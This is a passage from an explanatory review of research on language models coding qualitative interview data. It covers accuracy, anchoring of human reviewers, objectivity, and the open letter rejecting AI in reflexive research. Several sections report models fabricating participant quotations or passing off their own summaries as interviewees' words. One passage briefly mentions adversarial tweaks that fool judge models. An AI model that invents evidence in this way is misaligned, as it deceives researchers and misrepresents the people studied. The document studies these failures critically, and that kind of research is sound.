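Versa produced 39 codes and the team produced 54, with 35 equivalent between the two sets. Versa missed 19 of the team's codes and added four, including "multiple surgeries", which the team had left out because participants often did not say which operation they were describing. Some of the team's codes came from the interview guide and from theories of behaviour, so a model given only the transcripts was unlikely to find all 54.

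Versa's themes differed from the team's more than its codes did. For women's experiences of fistula, Versa produced "physical symptoms" and "emotional impact", which a reader could guess from the research question. Three of the team's themes were more specific ("urinary incontinence while sleeping", "wearing a diaper or padding" and "self-hatred"), but the fourth, "negative emotions", was no more specific than Versa's.

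The most serious fault was that four of the eight excerpts Versa quoted to illustrate its two themes were not the women's words. One, attributed to Participant 4, began "Emotionally, the respondent faced significant distress", which is in the third person and reads like a sentence from one of the model's own summaries. Versa's input for the final analysis included those summaries but not the transcripts, so it may have quoted its own text as a participant's.

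Pechilis also ran a second analysis in which Versa had the team's codebook. Of the 11 excerpts it produced, two were paraphrases and one came from a different woman than the one named. Genuine quotations could also mislead. One woman recalled people telling her that nobody can operate on a bladder and that she was meant to die. Versa's excerpt stopped there, but her next sentence was "So, I said to myself, why don't I commit suicide and die?" Searching the transcripts with a script can catch invented quotations, but not an excerpt that ends one sentence too early, which the team could recognize because they already knew the interviews.

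Versa also dropped words that are unusual in American English. Many participants described their daily work as "digging" and carrying a "jerrycan". The model kept the general idea of physical activity but left out both words, losing some detail about what these women do each day.

Pechilis and colleagues report that Versa was six times as fast as the team, taking 2.5 hours instead of 15. The team's 15 hours cover the codebook (9) and the written analysis (6), but not the 59 hours it spent applying codes to the transcripts. Versa did not apply codes, which Pechilis and colleagues describe as beyond its abilities. But GPT-4o has applied codebooks to passages in several other studies, so a team might save the most time by using a model for this step. A team that relied on Versa's analysis would need extra time to check the quotations.

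Pechilis knew which analysis was which when comparing them, and two colleagues reviewed the comparison. That knowledge matters little for the invented quotations, which anyone can check, but more for judgements about narrative depth. GPT-4o is now an old model, and many newer ones can read all 17 transcripts at once, which would remove the step of summarising summaries.

Child Trends' *A Case Study on Using AI to Analyze Qualitative Interview Transcripts* (2025) inductively and deductively analyzed interviews with women who had used sexual and reproductive health services. It reached a similar overall conclusion, that AI should support traditional methods and not replace them.

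### Scoring codes without an answer key

Pechilis and colleagues treated the human analysis as the gold standard, which is awkward for inductive coding, where a code that only one analyst has is not necessarily a mistake. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, propose comparing each coder with the whole group of coders instead. Their software uses a language model to merge codes that mean nearly the same thing, such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User". It then calculates four measures for each coder, human or machine:

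- *Coverage* is the share of the merged list that the coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
- *Overlap* is the same share after removing the coder's own contribution from the list.
- *Novelty* is how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- *Divergence* is how far the coder's distribution of codes differs from that of the others.

The first three measures can be applied in simplified form to the Ugandan study by treating the research team as one coder and Versa as another. Their merged list has 58 codes. The 35 that both found count twice and the other 23 count once, for a total of 93. Versa found the 35 shared codes and 4 others, which add up to 74 (35 × 2 + 4), so its coverage is 74/93, or 80%.

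| | Research team | Versa |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 54 | 39 |
| Coverage | 96% | 80% |
| Overlap | 90% | 65% |
| Codes the other did not find | 19 | 4 |

Versa's results look respectable here, though it added little. The method compares only codes, so the invented quotations and vague themes do not affect the figures.

To test whether the measures expose bad coding, Chen and colleagues had four people and four machine coders code 127 messages between the designers and users of Physics Lab, a learning program. The machine coders all used the same model, Gemma 3 27B, with different prompts. The team then made two sabotaged versions of one machine coder. They told one to produce far too many codes and gave the other an invented conversation unrelated to the real messages.

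| Sabotaged coder | Coverage | Overlap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many codes | 78.7% | 57.9% | 67.3% |
| Codes from an unrelated conversation | 35.6% | 15.6% | 75.7% |

Before the sabotage, this coder's divergence was 64.9%, so divergence detected the irrelevant codes but barely changed when there were too many codes. Producing too many codes improved coverage, overlap and novelty. A researcher who chose the model with the highest coverage might therefore pick one that codes excessively, so researchers should also check the number of codes.

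High divergence is also ambiguous, since a coder may differ from the group by coding something everyone else missed. Half the coders in this test were versions of the same model, which pulls the group's consensus towards whatever that model tends to code. Researchers can use the measures to decide whose codes to read first, but someone still has to check those codes against the data.

### Pew's trials with religious restrictions

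Teams can also make the coding decisions themselves and use AI only to find the evidence. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, publishes yearly data on how governments and societies in 198 countries and territories restrict religion. Five trained coders spend about four months answering more than 30 questions for each country, such as whether the government harassed religious groups. They spend most of that time searching constitutions and reports by governments, the United Nations and human rights organisations for relevant laws and events, and then decide how each one counts under the codebook.

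*Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?* (Majumdar and Bestvater, 2026) describes two trials of commercial tools that answer questions from documents and cite their sources.

| | NotebookLM (Google) | Nexis+ AI (LexisNexis) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the trial | December 2024 to February 2025 | July to August 2025 |
| Job | Find and summarise information in Pew's standard sources | Search licensed news articles, with no list of sources |
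| Earlier human codes | 2021 | 2020 and 2022 |
| All codebook questions | Germany, Iceland, Jamaica, Nigeria, Singapore | None |
| Some questions | Canada, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Syria, Turkmenistan | Canada, Egypt, Germany, Jamaica, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea |

Pew's coders verified every citation and compared the tools' summaries with the results of the earlier human coding. Checking citations can catch claims that the source does not support, but not omissions, such as an attack on a mosque that the tool never mentioned. Comparing the summaries with the earlier coding can catch such an omission if the original coders recorded the attack. Omissions matter most for questions that require a count of incidents, which NotebookLM had to answer for Canada, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan.

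The earlier codes are a less certain standard for the Nexis+ AI trial. For 2022, the coders had used only Pew's standard sources, so an incident that only the tool reported could be either an error or a real event missing from those sources. The trial's two questions about COVID-19 restrictions in 2020 allow a closer comparison because the coders had also used news reports to answer them.

The time such a tool saves depends on both the search and the checking. A researcher can confirm in a minute or two that a cited page describes a police raid, but has to read all of a 300-page report to confirm that it contains no other raid, which is the reading that the tool was meant to save.

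Two senior researchers at Nesta, a British innovation charity, also tried using NotebookLM for analysis rather than search. They concluded that it was not quite ready to replace human-led qualitative analysis for their purposes.

### The Smart Coder framework

*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Smart Coder, a framework that gives the model a larger share of the work. People write the codebook and the model applies it. The framework has three phases. In the first, researchers revise the instructions until the model's codes agree with human codes on a few test transcripts, with a kappa above 0.61. In the second, they decide how the model should reason from the text to a code. In the third, the model codes each transcript several times, and people review the cases where its codes vary.

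The team tested the framework with GPT-4.1 on interviews with 72 mathematics teachers in New Jersey and Florida. The model scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on four themes, such as whether the teacher understood how two quantities change together. Two experts had agreed on the reference scores. The table shows results for the 60 transcripts that the team had not used to develop the prompts.

| Prompt | Kappa, first draft | Kappa, refined instructions | All four scores right, refined instructions |
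|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.43 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Examples, majority of ten runs | 0.37 | 0.53 | 38% |
| Examples and reasoning steps | 0.36 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Examples, reasoning steps, majority of ten runs | 0.38 | 0.61 | 45% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised agreement when the model was given the refined instructions but lowered it when the model was given the first draft of them. One explanation is that such reasoning makes a model apply a misinterpreted code more thoroughly. Tang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to get the instructions right before trying anything more elaborate.

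The test in the first phase used five transcripts, or 20 scores, which was too few to evaluate the prompts and settings reliably. The chosen prompt passed with a kappa above 0.61, but with examples alone it reached only 0.49 on the 60 new transcripts. Four candidate prompts got identical results in the small test, as did every setting the team tried for repeated runs, so the team could not use the test to choose between them.

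Some of the gains are also smaller than they look. For the theme about changing quantities, taking the majority of ten runs raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.49. Percent agreement rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of about two transcripts out of 60. Kappa moved so much because nearly all the transcripts had the same score on that theme.

Even with the best prompt, more than half of the transcripts had at least one wrong score. Smart Coder leaves these errors to human review, but the figures describe the model's codes before that review. The quality of the final codes would depend on whether the unstable answers are the wrong ones and how well a reviewer corrects them.

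### A model as a discussion partner

Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*, used a model's reasons to revise a codebook, as Dunivin did. They worked with GPT-4o on interviews with 104 artists about the lasting effects of taking part in the arts. They wanted to find passages about meaningful relationships formed through a shared interest in the arts. Two researchers and the model each coded the same ten passages. All three had to give the evidence for each code and the reasoning that connected the evidence to the code.

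In the first round, the model marked a passage that both researchers had missed, in which an artist described becoming friends with a school janitor over poetry. The researchers' definition covered connections made in youth arts programmes, and they disagreed at first on whether this friendship counted. They decided the model's reasoning was sound and widened the definition to any bond formed or deepened through the arts.

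In the second round, the model rejected a passage about two mentors who had bonded over their passion for arts mentoring, on the grounds that this differs from a passion for the arts. This time the researchers kept their own view but added mentoring to the definition. After a third round, all three coders agreed on all ten passages.

The researchers and the model then coded 100 new passages separately. The model found 45 of the 51 that the researchers had marked and wrongly marked another 12 to 14, depending on the run (an average F1 of about 0.82). One of the wrongly marked passages described two students who had become friends at a football camp. The model had applied the criterion of a shared passion but not the requirement that it be for the arts. In other cases, the researchers concluded that the disagreement came from an ambiguity in their definition.

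The study had no comparison group, so a third researcher might have raised the same questions, or better ones. Widening the definition also changed what the study measures, from an effect of youth programmes to an effect of the arts in general. That may suit the project, but the model's argument about one janitor doesn't justify changing the research question. Jiang and colleagues recorded each change and what prompted it, so readers can judge whether it was warranted.

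Fusaroli (2026), in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models*, treats disagreement as the main purpose of using a model. In a two-day workshop at Aarhus University in November 2026, 17 participants used models to code how autistic and non-autistic children and their caregivers repair misunderstandings in conversation. Fusaroli argues that a model that applies a codebook literally is useful because its disagreements with experts may reveal a rule that nobody wrote down, a gap in the scheme, or a case that the text alone cannot settle. This use does not require the model to understand its own perspective, which *From bullshit to friction* argues models cannot do.

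### People drift towards the codes they are shown

The researchers in Jiang's study coded their passages before they considered the model's reasoning, but in many coding tools people see the model's suggestions first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect of seeing the suggestions first in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main part used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and a codebook with 20 codes. Five people coded each quote, and a code counted if at least three of them assigned it.

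One group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's codes as a list of suggested tags, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's codes that at least three of five people also assigned | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1, scored against the people's codes | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes coded "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
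| Average seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |

The F1 score and the count of 19 come from the group with the plain list. Labelling the suggestions as coming from AI made little difference to how helpful people found them.

The third row shows how suggestions can change a finding. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination without suggestions but tied for second with them. A health department that read the codes made with suggestions might have spent its money on publishing statistics.

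Suggestions did not save time either. The groups that saw them took longer, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions' quality. People who saw suggestions felt that they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks, the one objective measure, about as often as the others.

The people may have followed the suggestions because the suggestions were good. Crowd workers overlook things, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the people who worked alone (0.47 and 0.44). When another group saw Llama's codes, Llama's F1 also rose to 0.79. Scoring Llama against the group that had seen GPT-4's codes would help to test this explanation. Llama's score should rise there too if suggestions mainly help people notice what is in the text, but much less if people simply follow whatever they see.

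GPT-4 helped to produce the answers it was scored against, so its score of 0.79 is not evidence that it codes well. Suggestions also inflate intercoder agreement. The share of GPT-4's codes that all five people assigned rose from 8% when they worked alone to 38% when the codes were already highlighted.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that experts, or people who know the community, may resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. But analysts also seem to be influenced, at least in inductive work. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), analysts who had seen a model's topics drew up different topic lists from those who had not. The analysts grew more comfortable with the suggestions over time, but still worried that the model was too sensitive to particular words and that its labels were too broad.

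People may accept a wrong code even for text they wrote themselves. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 survey participants to chatbots that asked follow-up questions, coded open-ended answers during the conversation, and asked respondents to confirm the codes. The respondents gave more detailed answers but enjoyed the survey slightly less. The coding was moderately accurate, though the chatbots had a slight tendency to assign codes that did not apply. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever they are asked.

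### What this does to human review

Many projects rely on a person to check the model's codes and correct mistakes. If reviewers tend to accept the codes they are shown, they will miss some mistakes, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

In the earlier example of posts about the police, independent human codes for 200 random posts per group removed a false 7-point difference between two equally disrespectful groups. Suppose instead that the human coders see the model's codes first and overrule only a third of its errors.

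| | Coders work independently | Coders see the model's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors found in 200 posts from group B | 27 | 9 |
| Model's apparent accuracy in group B | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| Corrected rate, group A | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Corrected rate, group B | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Most of the false difference remains after the correction. The researchers could also report a reassuring accuracy figure and truthfully write that people had checked the codes.

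For more than 10,000 annotations in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual data set for inferring characteristics of speakers from what they write or say, people coded first and saw the model's answer afterwards, so it could not influence their initial coding. The model was still useful as a second reader. For example, it caught that the human coders had not applied the code "vegetarian" to an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. An expert then settled the disagreements.

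Coding first takes as much human time as coding without a model, so it makes sense for a random sample but not for the whole data set. A reviewer may still catch obvious errors in the remaining passages, such as an invented quotation, but the number of corrections is not an estimate of the number of errors.

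## Arguments about meaning and objectivity

Using human codes to correct a model's errors assumes that some codes are better than others. Many qualitative researchers reject that assumption for their own work, and in 2025 several hundred of them publicly rejected using models for that work.

### Reflexive thematic analysis

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads the material repeatedly, codes it, and builds the codes into themes. *Understanding the evolution of trust in a participatory health research partnership* explains that they distinguish it from thematic analysis that relies on intercoder agreement or a codebook. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation* quotes their description of themes as "creative and interpretive stories about the data". The researcher's assumptions and skill shape the themes, so nobody expects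 two researchers to produce the same ones.

In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of communication between patients and health providers in Jordan, one researcher led the coding, looking for what people stated outright and for the meanings they attached to strength, responsibility, authority and care. A second researcher read six early transcripts, and when the two understood a passage differently, they questioned their assumptions and considered other themes. The second reading was not meant to verify the codes or reach consensus. The lead researcher made the final decisions, and the team did not calculate an agreement score.

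Suppose two researchers read the remark about young police officers who "got a badge and a gun" and think they are special. One grew up in a heavily policed neighbourhood and hears a threat, while the other has a brother in the police and hears a complaint about young officers' vanity. In a study that treats coding as measurement, they would have to agree on one code. In a reflexive study, they might use the difference to ask what authority means to this speaker, and the lead researcher would tell readers how personal experience shaped the final interpretation.

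The method still requires quotations to support the interpretation and the researcher to deal with cases that do not fit. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, one researcher did all the coding but met regularly with a colleague who had helped run the discussion groups and could challenge the interpretations.

### The open letter

Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine (2025) argue in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* that models have no place in this kind of work, even for initial coding. The letter appeared online in December 2025, backed by 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Glessmer, who welcomes the letter in the blog post *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises its three grounds: models cannot make meaning, people should do qualitative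 research, and the technology harms workers and the environment.

The letter's title and abstract limit the rejection to reflexive approaches. The first two grounds hardly apply when a political scientist has a model apply a populism codebook to 10,000 speeches. But the letter also includes the sentence "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", and some critics read the letter as rejecting models in qualitative research generally. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, argues against a categorical rejection in "qualitative analysis". Evidence that models can apply a codebook counts against the general rejection but has little bearing on the one limited to reflexive approaches.

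### Whether a model can make meaning

Jowsey and colleagues describe a model as simulated intelligence that predicts text statistically, without understanding the world or the meaning of language. This can be read as a forecast that models will produce poor analyses, which better models could prove wrong, or as an argument about what an interpretation is. When the lead researcher in Jordan connects a patient's remark with strength, readers can ask what in that researcher's background led to the connection. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, argue that a model cannot hold "a single, describable point-of-view", so it cannot give readers this basis for trust or criticism. A model will describe its background if asked, but the description will be invented.

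De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, replies that nobody can observe understanding directly, even in other people. The mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. De Paoli similarly proposes that researchers ask whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's.

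De Paoli tested this on data that Jowsey and other colleagues had used in an earlier paper. They had given Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the transcripts from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, based on 12 parents and 21 practitioners, and asked for a complete thematic analysis in one prompt. Copilot produced eight themes, all about parents. It fabricated seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

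De Paoli instead had GPT-4o code one interview at a time, merge duplicate codes, and then group the remaining codes into themes. Merging reduced the codes from 146 to 52 for the parents' interviews and from 115 to 49 for the practitioners'. This time the model produced themes for both groups. De Paoli checked 21 of the quotations and traced all of them to the transcripts, though the model had shortened four.

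This shows that Copilot's failure was largely due to the procedure, but the new results have weaknesses too. One shortened quotation, as De Paoli prints it, joins two parts of a sentence without marking the cut, which most journals would not accept. The sample of 21 quotations was also small. Even if 10% of all the quotations had been invented, there would have been about a 10% chance that the sample contained none of them.

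The model's themes matched the original ones only loosely. De Paoli matched nine of the 11 original themes to the model's, mostly by comparing labels, and found a counterpart for a tenth, on trauma, in another run. But the model had "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies" where the original researchers had "façade", a sub-theme about a way of coping. "Façade" is an interpretation of what the parents were doing, while the model's label only names a topic.

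De Paoli does not think the model did better than the original researchers, and doubts that the opposing philosophical positions can be reconciled. The test counters the view that a model's output must be worthless, but it does not address the view that an interpretation must come from a person, because people who hold that view would object even to a perfect output.

Other critics look for a role that does not require the model to make meaning. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that a model can provoke reflexivity without possessing it. Goh is chief executive of AILYZE, which sells an AI platform for qualitative research, and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Goh's main example is a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which a model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one disagreement,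 the model counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, and the researchers had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning.

Reflexive researchers do not judge an analysis by agreement, so the 96% figure is irrelevant to them. The anecdote is better evidence because it shows a model's answer changing how people thought about their data, which did not require the model to understand the child. A second human reader might have raised the same question, but not every researcher has a second reader.

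Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, similarly suggest using models to find alternative readings and cases that contradict an interpretation. They propose "technological reflexivity", in which researchers document their prompts, watch for model bias, protect participants' privacy and keep control of the interpretation. They also recommend validating models on held-out passages. This fits codebook research better than reflexive research, because someone has to decide which codes count as right.

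### Research as a human practice

The second ground is what researchers and participants lose when a model does the coding. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions under which sound knowledge can emerge. In reflexive analysis, researchers come to understand their data largely by coding it. A researcher who spends three weeks with 14 interviews might notice that one woman changes the subject whenever her husband comes up, and remember this when another woman does the same. A finished list of codes doesn't give the researcher this familiarity with the interviews. Participants may also have agreed to talk because they expected a person to listen.

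Some advocates of AI tools accept part of this. Nguyen-Trung and Friese, two of the letter's critics, complain in a follow-up article that people often use models for mechanical questions, such as how often a phrase occurs, where an interpretive method would be appropriate (summarized in Glessmer, 2026). The summary also includes a warning that researchers who skip manual coding do not get to know their data well enough.

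In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that rejecting language models completely would be a mistake that could cut qualitative research off from wider developments. They compare models with the software that qualitative researchers already use, and argue that a model can be a legitimate support if the researcher stays closely in control. The comparison is limited because a model that proposes codes takes part in the interpretation, whereas the researchers in Jordan used NVivo, one such program, to organise and retrieve their data and did the interpretation themselves.

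In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh (2026) shares the letter's core concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh would separate AI-led from human-led analysis and ask who has the authority to decide what the data mean. By that standard, a researcher who codes by hand and then asks a model for counterexamples is still leading the analysis.

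The line is harder to draw when the model assigns codes. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI tools that software developers want, restricted models to a codebook that people had approved and required them to give reasons before each code. The researchers write that they never delegated interpretive authority. But deciding whether "they figure they're somebody special" counts as disrespect requires interpretation, and a model that makes thousands of such decisions does a good deal of interpreting, even if a person can overrule it. The researchers acknowledge that their safeguards do not settle whether machines can interpret human meaning.

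The researchers who studied the schoolchildren say two assistants would have needed most of an academic year to analyse the transcripts by hand. Goh also argues that poorer institutions cannot afford this, so without models the experiences of many patients, workers and migrants go unheard. This is a strong argument against banning models from all qualitative research. It is weaker against rejecting them only for reflexive analysis, since a team with hundreds of transcripts and little money can use a codebook instead.

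Goh attributes the letter to a defensive professional identity, formed when qualitative researchers had to fight for recognition against quantitative ones. Even if so, that doesn't show the letter's argument is wrong. Most participants in this debate have a professional stake in it. Braun and Clarke are defending the method they created, Friese has proposed a method of analysing data in conversation with AI, and De Paoli's test used a procedure that De Paoli had published earlier. Goh's stake is also financial.

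### Harm to workers and the environment

The third ground is the harm AI does to workers and the environment, which does not depend on what models can do. Companies employ people to filter violent and abusive material out of AI systems, and data centres use large amounts of energy. Goh, who otherwise rejects the letter, agrees that these harms deserve serious attention and mentions workers in Kenya and the Philippines who do such work for poverty wages. The objection is especially awkward for social scientists who study exploitation, because they would be using a product of it to analyse what exploited people told them. Jowsey and colleagues connect these harms to their other two grounds. If a model adds nothing legitimate to reflexive analysis, even a small harm is unjustified.

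Greenhalgh replies that ethical and environmental risks call for better governance. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many models are open and can run on a researcher's own computer. A small local model may use less energy, but its developers may still have relied on badly paid workers to prepare its training data.

One small project probably uses little energy compared with training a model or serving its other users. But energy use grows quickly when researchers follow the advice to use several models and repeated runs, so a more careful study can do more environmental harm. Marston and colleagues, for example, needed 48,300 answers to compare 46 configurations in their test on 150 invented refugee interviews.

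If this is a good reason to reject models, it is also a reason to reject them for codebook research and for writing emails. Limiting the rejection to reflexive research makes sense only when this reason is combined with the other two reasons.

### If experts could not tell the difference

If experts could not tell a model's codes, quotations and themes from those of an experienced colleague, objections about invented quotations, shallow themes and missed irony would no longer hold. Nor would the claim that a model can never find deeper meanings in a text, at least if experts can recognise such meanings when reading the analysis.

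The objection that a model's interpretation has no person behind it would still apply even if the model imitated a researcher perfectly. In a reflexive study, readers use the researcher's account of their own background to judge the analysis. A model could write that growing up near a police station had made it wary of officers, and experts might find this convincing, but it would be false. Perfect imitation would make the problem worse, because readers could no longer detect the falsehood.

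Researchers would also still lose familiarity with the data, but the same thing happens when a professor hands all the coding to a research assistant and knows the interviews only second-hand. Anyone who objects to models on this ground should also object to that arrangement, or explain why being able to discuss the interviews with the assistant makes up for the loss.

Harm to workers and the environment would remain unless companies changed how they build and run models. Privacy would also remain a concern for any model that processes interviews on a company's servers.

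The objection that a model has no personal history would be much weaker for codebook research. A team that wants to know how often politicians use populist rhetoric does not need a coder with one. But an expert who checks the model's coding one transcript at a time could still miss a small error that the model makes in the same direction across thousands.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Some people hope that models will make coding more objective. Nguyen and Welch (2025), whom De Paoli quotes, warn against trusting models as "neutral or objective research instruments". De Paoli replies that this misunderstands the research, which studies people and models working together. The two sides therefore agree that the model alone is not a neutral instrument. But "objective" can mean at least three things, and a coder can have one of these qualities without the others:

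- It gives the same answer each time.
- It is free of any one person's viewpoint.
- It is true to the material.

A script that codes "use of force" whenever the word "gun" appears will always give the same answer for the same text, but it will wrongly code a mention of a glue gun. A panel of ten people with different backgrounds depends less on any one viewpoint, but its majority may change from week to week. One attentive reader with strong opinions may still give the truest account of an interview.

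Some models come close to perfect consistency, as experiments with repeated runs have shown, but that gives no information about the other two qualities.

A model has one advantage over the researcher in that it has no personal stake in the result, although it may favor the result the researcher expects if the prompt reveals it. But a model without a stake can still have a viewpoint. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, use the term "illusion of objectivity" for the false belief that AI tools have no standpoint or can represent every standpoint. They argue that the tools carry the standpoints of their training data and developers.

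This is compatible with Beltoft and Galke's view that a model cannot hold a describable point of view. A model can favour some readings over others, as when a party's name changes how it codes a sentence, without having a position it could honestly describe to readers.

Messeri and Crockett draw on an older distinction between weak and strong objectivity. Weak objectivity ignores researchers' standpoints. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook what they had in common for a neutral view. Strong objectivity takes standpoints into account and includes people with different ones, who can notice one another's assumptions. By this standard, two coders who explain their standpoints and why they disagree are more objective than a model whose leanings nobody has examined.

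Researchers who treat coding as measurement usually assume that a passage has a correct code, whereas *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, a reflexive study, rejects the assumption that the data contain a single objective truth. Reflexive researchers still cannot accept just any reading. An invented quotation is false in both traditions, and so is a theme that the interviews contradict.

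### Where human choices enter a model's code

Suppose a model codes the badge-and-gun remark as "disrespect". People have influenced that code at every stage:

1. Developers choose the text that the model learns from. Beltoft and Galke point out that groups who publish little, or whose traditions are mainly oral, appear in it rarely or inaccurately. If the text contains many crime stories and few conversations like this one, the model may associate a gun with violence more strongly than the speaker did.
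2. Developers then tune the model by rewarding some answers over others. If raters preferred polite and cautious answers, the model may hesitate to attribute contempt to a police officer.
3. The vendor sets rules about sensitive subjects and decides which version of the model handles a request. Beltoft and Galke warn that a web interface may send requests that seem easy to a weaker model without telling the user.
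4. The researcher decides what to look for and how to define it. "Disrespect" could cover an officer's general attitude, or only words and actions directed at a particular person. Under the narrower definition, this remark would not count.
5. The researcher also writes the prompt and the output rules. If the model sees one sentence instead of the whole conversation, it cannot use the context. If it may return only one code, it cannot record both disrespect and inexperience.

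The output is a short label, perhaps with a confidence score of 0.92, and shows none of these choices. Messeri and Crockett write that such choices "disappear behind the objective sheen of a quantitative model", especially for people who did not build the model. A researcher who uses a commercial model can describe stages four and five in full but usually knows little about the first three.

A long history also shapes a human coder's judgement, but readers expect a person to have opinions and are more likely to ask about them. They are less likely to question a number that comes out the same on every run. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks described as objective, for difficult tasks and under heavy workloads. All three conditions are common when a research team has thousands of passages to code. Messeri and Crockett also cite evidence that people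 prefer simple, quantitative explanations, and that people can feel they understand something when they don't.

### Four assumptions about models as judges

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question four assumptions that researchers make when they let models score or label text. Most of their examples come from computer science, where models often judge other models' output, but coding data is one of the three uses they discuss.

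The first claim is that a model can stand in for human judgement. Researchers usually support this by showing that a model's scores correlate with human ones, which helps only if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. They also examined how studies used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people had rated for fluency and other qualities. The original raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. One later study gave its model a scale from 1 to 3, another used a scale up to 100, and a third did not define fluency at all. All three reported a score for "fluency", although their models had not done the same task as the human raters.

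The second assumption is that models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes replace the definition in the prompt with their own, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A model might likewise confuse "disrespect" with "discrimination" because the two often occur together. The reasons it gives may not reveal the confusion.

They also cite attacks in which small changes to a text made models classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless. Such attacks matter less for interviews, since few interviewees are trying to fool a model. They could matter for public consultations if lobbyists learned that a model would be coding the submissions.

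The third assumption is that researchers can safely use models to scale up evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues worry about models that help train or test one another, because related models tend to favour each other's output. A social scientist runs a similar risk when one model suggests the codes, a second from the same company applies them, and a third checks the result. The three may agree because they learned the same associations.

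The last assumption is that models save money. They usually do for the researcher, but others may be harmed. Chehbouni and colleagues point to crowd workers who could lose their main income, and to the energy and water that models use. They compare the enthusiasm for models to the early reception of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers welcomed it as cheap and scalable, and only later confronted its low wages and declining data quality.

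Chehbouni and colleagues think models could still be useful, for example by sparing people from having to label traumatic material. Much of the evidence they cite comes from models now several generations old, so newer ones may follow definitions better. Better models would help with the second assumption but do little for the others.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett worry about what happens to researchers who trust AI tools. Besides the illusion of objectivity, they describe two others.

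People under the illusion of explanatory depth think they understand something more deeply than they do. A researcher who has a model code 2,000 interviews may know that 31% of interviewees mention distrust of the police and feel well informed, without being able to explain why any of them distrust the police. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who had searched the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge.

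The other is the illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers think they are considering every possible question but consider only those that suit the tool. Models make it easy to count topics in transcripts. Questions about pauses, tone of voice, or what nobody in a village will talk about are harder to delegate to a model, so researchers may gradually stop asking them. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, they used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less often, because questionnaires were easier to run there.

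More accurate models would not remove these risks, because both illusions come from how people use and trust the tools. The argument would apply even to a model that experts could not tell from a human colleague. Messeri and Crockett expect models that seem more human to increase the risks.

Messeri and Crockett have little evidence about coding itself, since most of the experiments they cite concern other tasks. In the closest test, by Schroeder and colleagues, suggested codes made crowd workers feel that they understood the task better but did not improve their results on comprehension checks, which covered the task rather than a body of interviews. For a direct test, two groups of researchers could analyse the same interviews, one by hand and one with a model. Each group would predict how well it would do on questions about the participants, then answer them. If the group with the model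 knew less but was equally confident, the result would support Messeri and Crockett's argument about this kind of work.

They don't want researchers to avoid AI altogether. They consider the risks low for routine tasks and for work the researcher could have done unaided, and they recommend teams whose members differ in background and training.

### Human coders are partial too

Many of these criticisms apply to people as well. Coders get tired, read selectively and favour the result they expect, and a party's name can sway them too. They also make mistakes in quotations. In the study that Copilot reanalysed, 3 of the 60 quotations in the published article had been altered, and De Paoli reports that researchers in some of the other studies had fabricated quotations.

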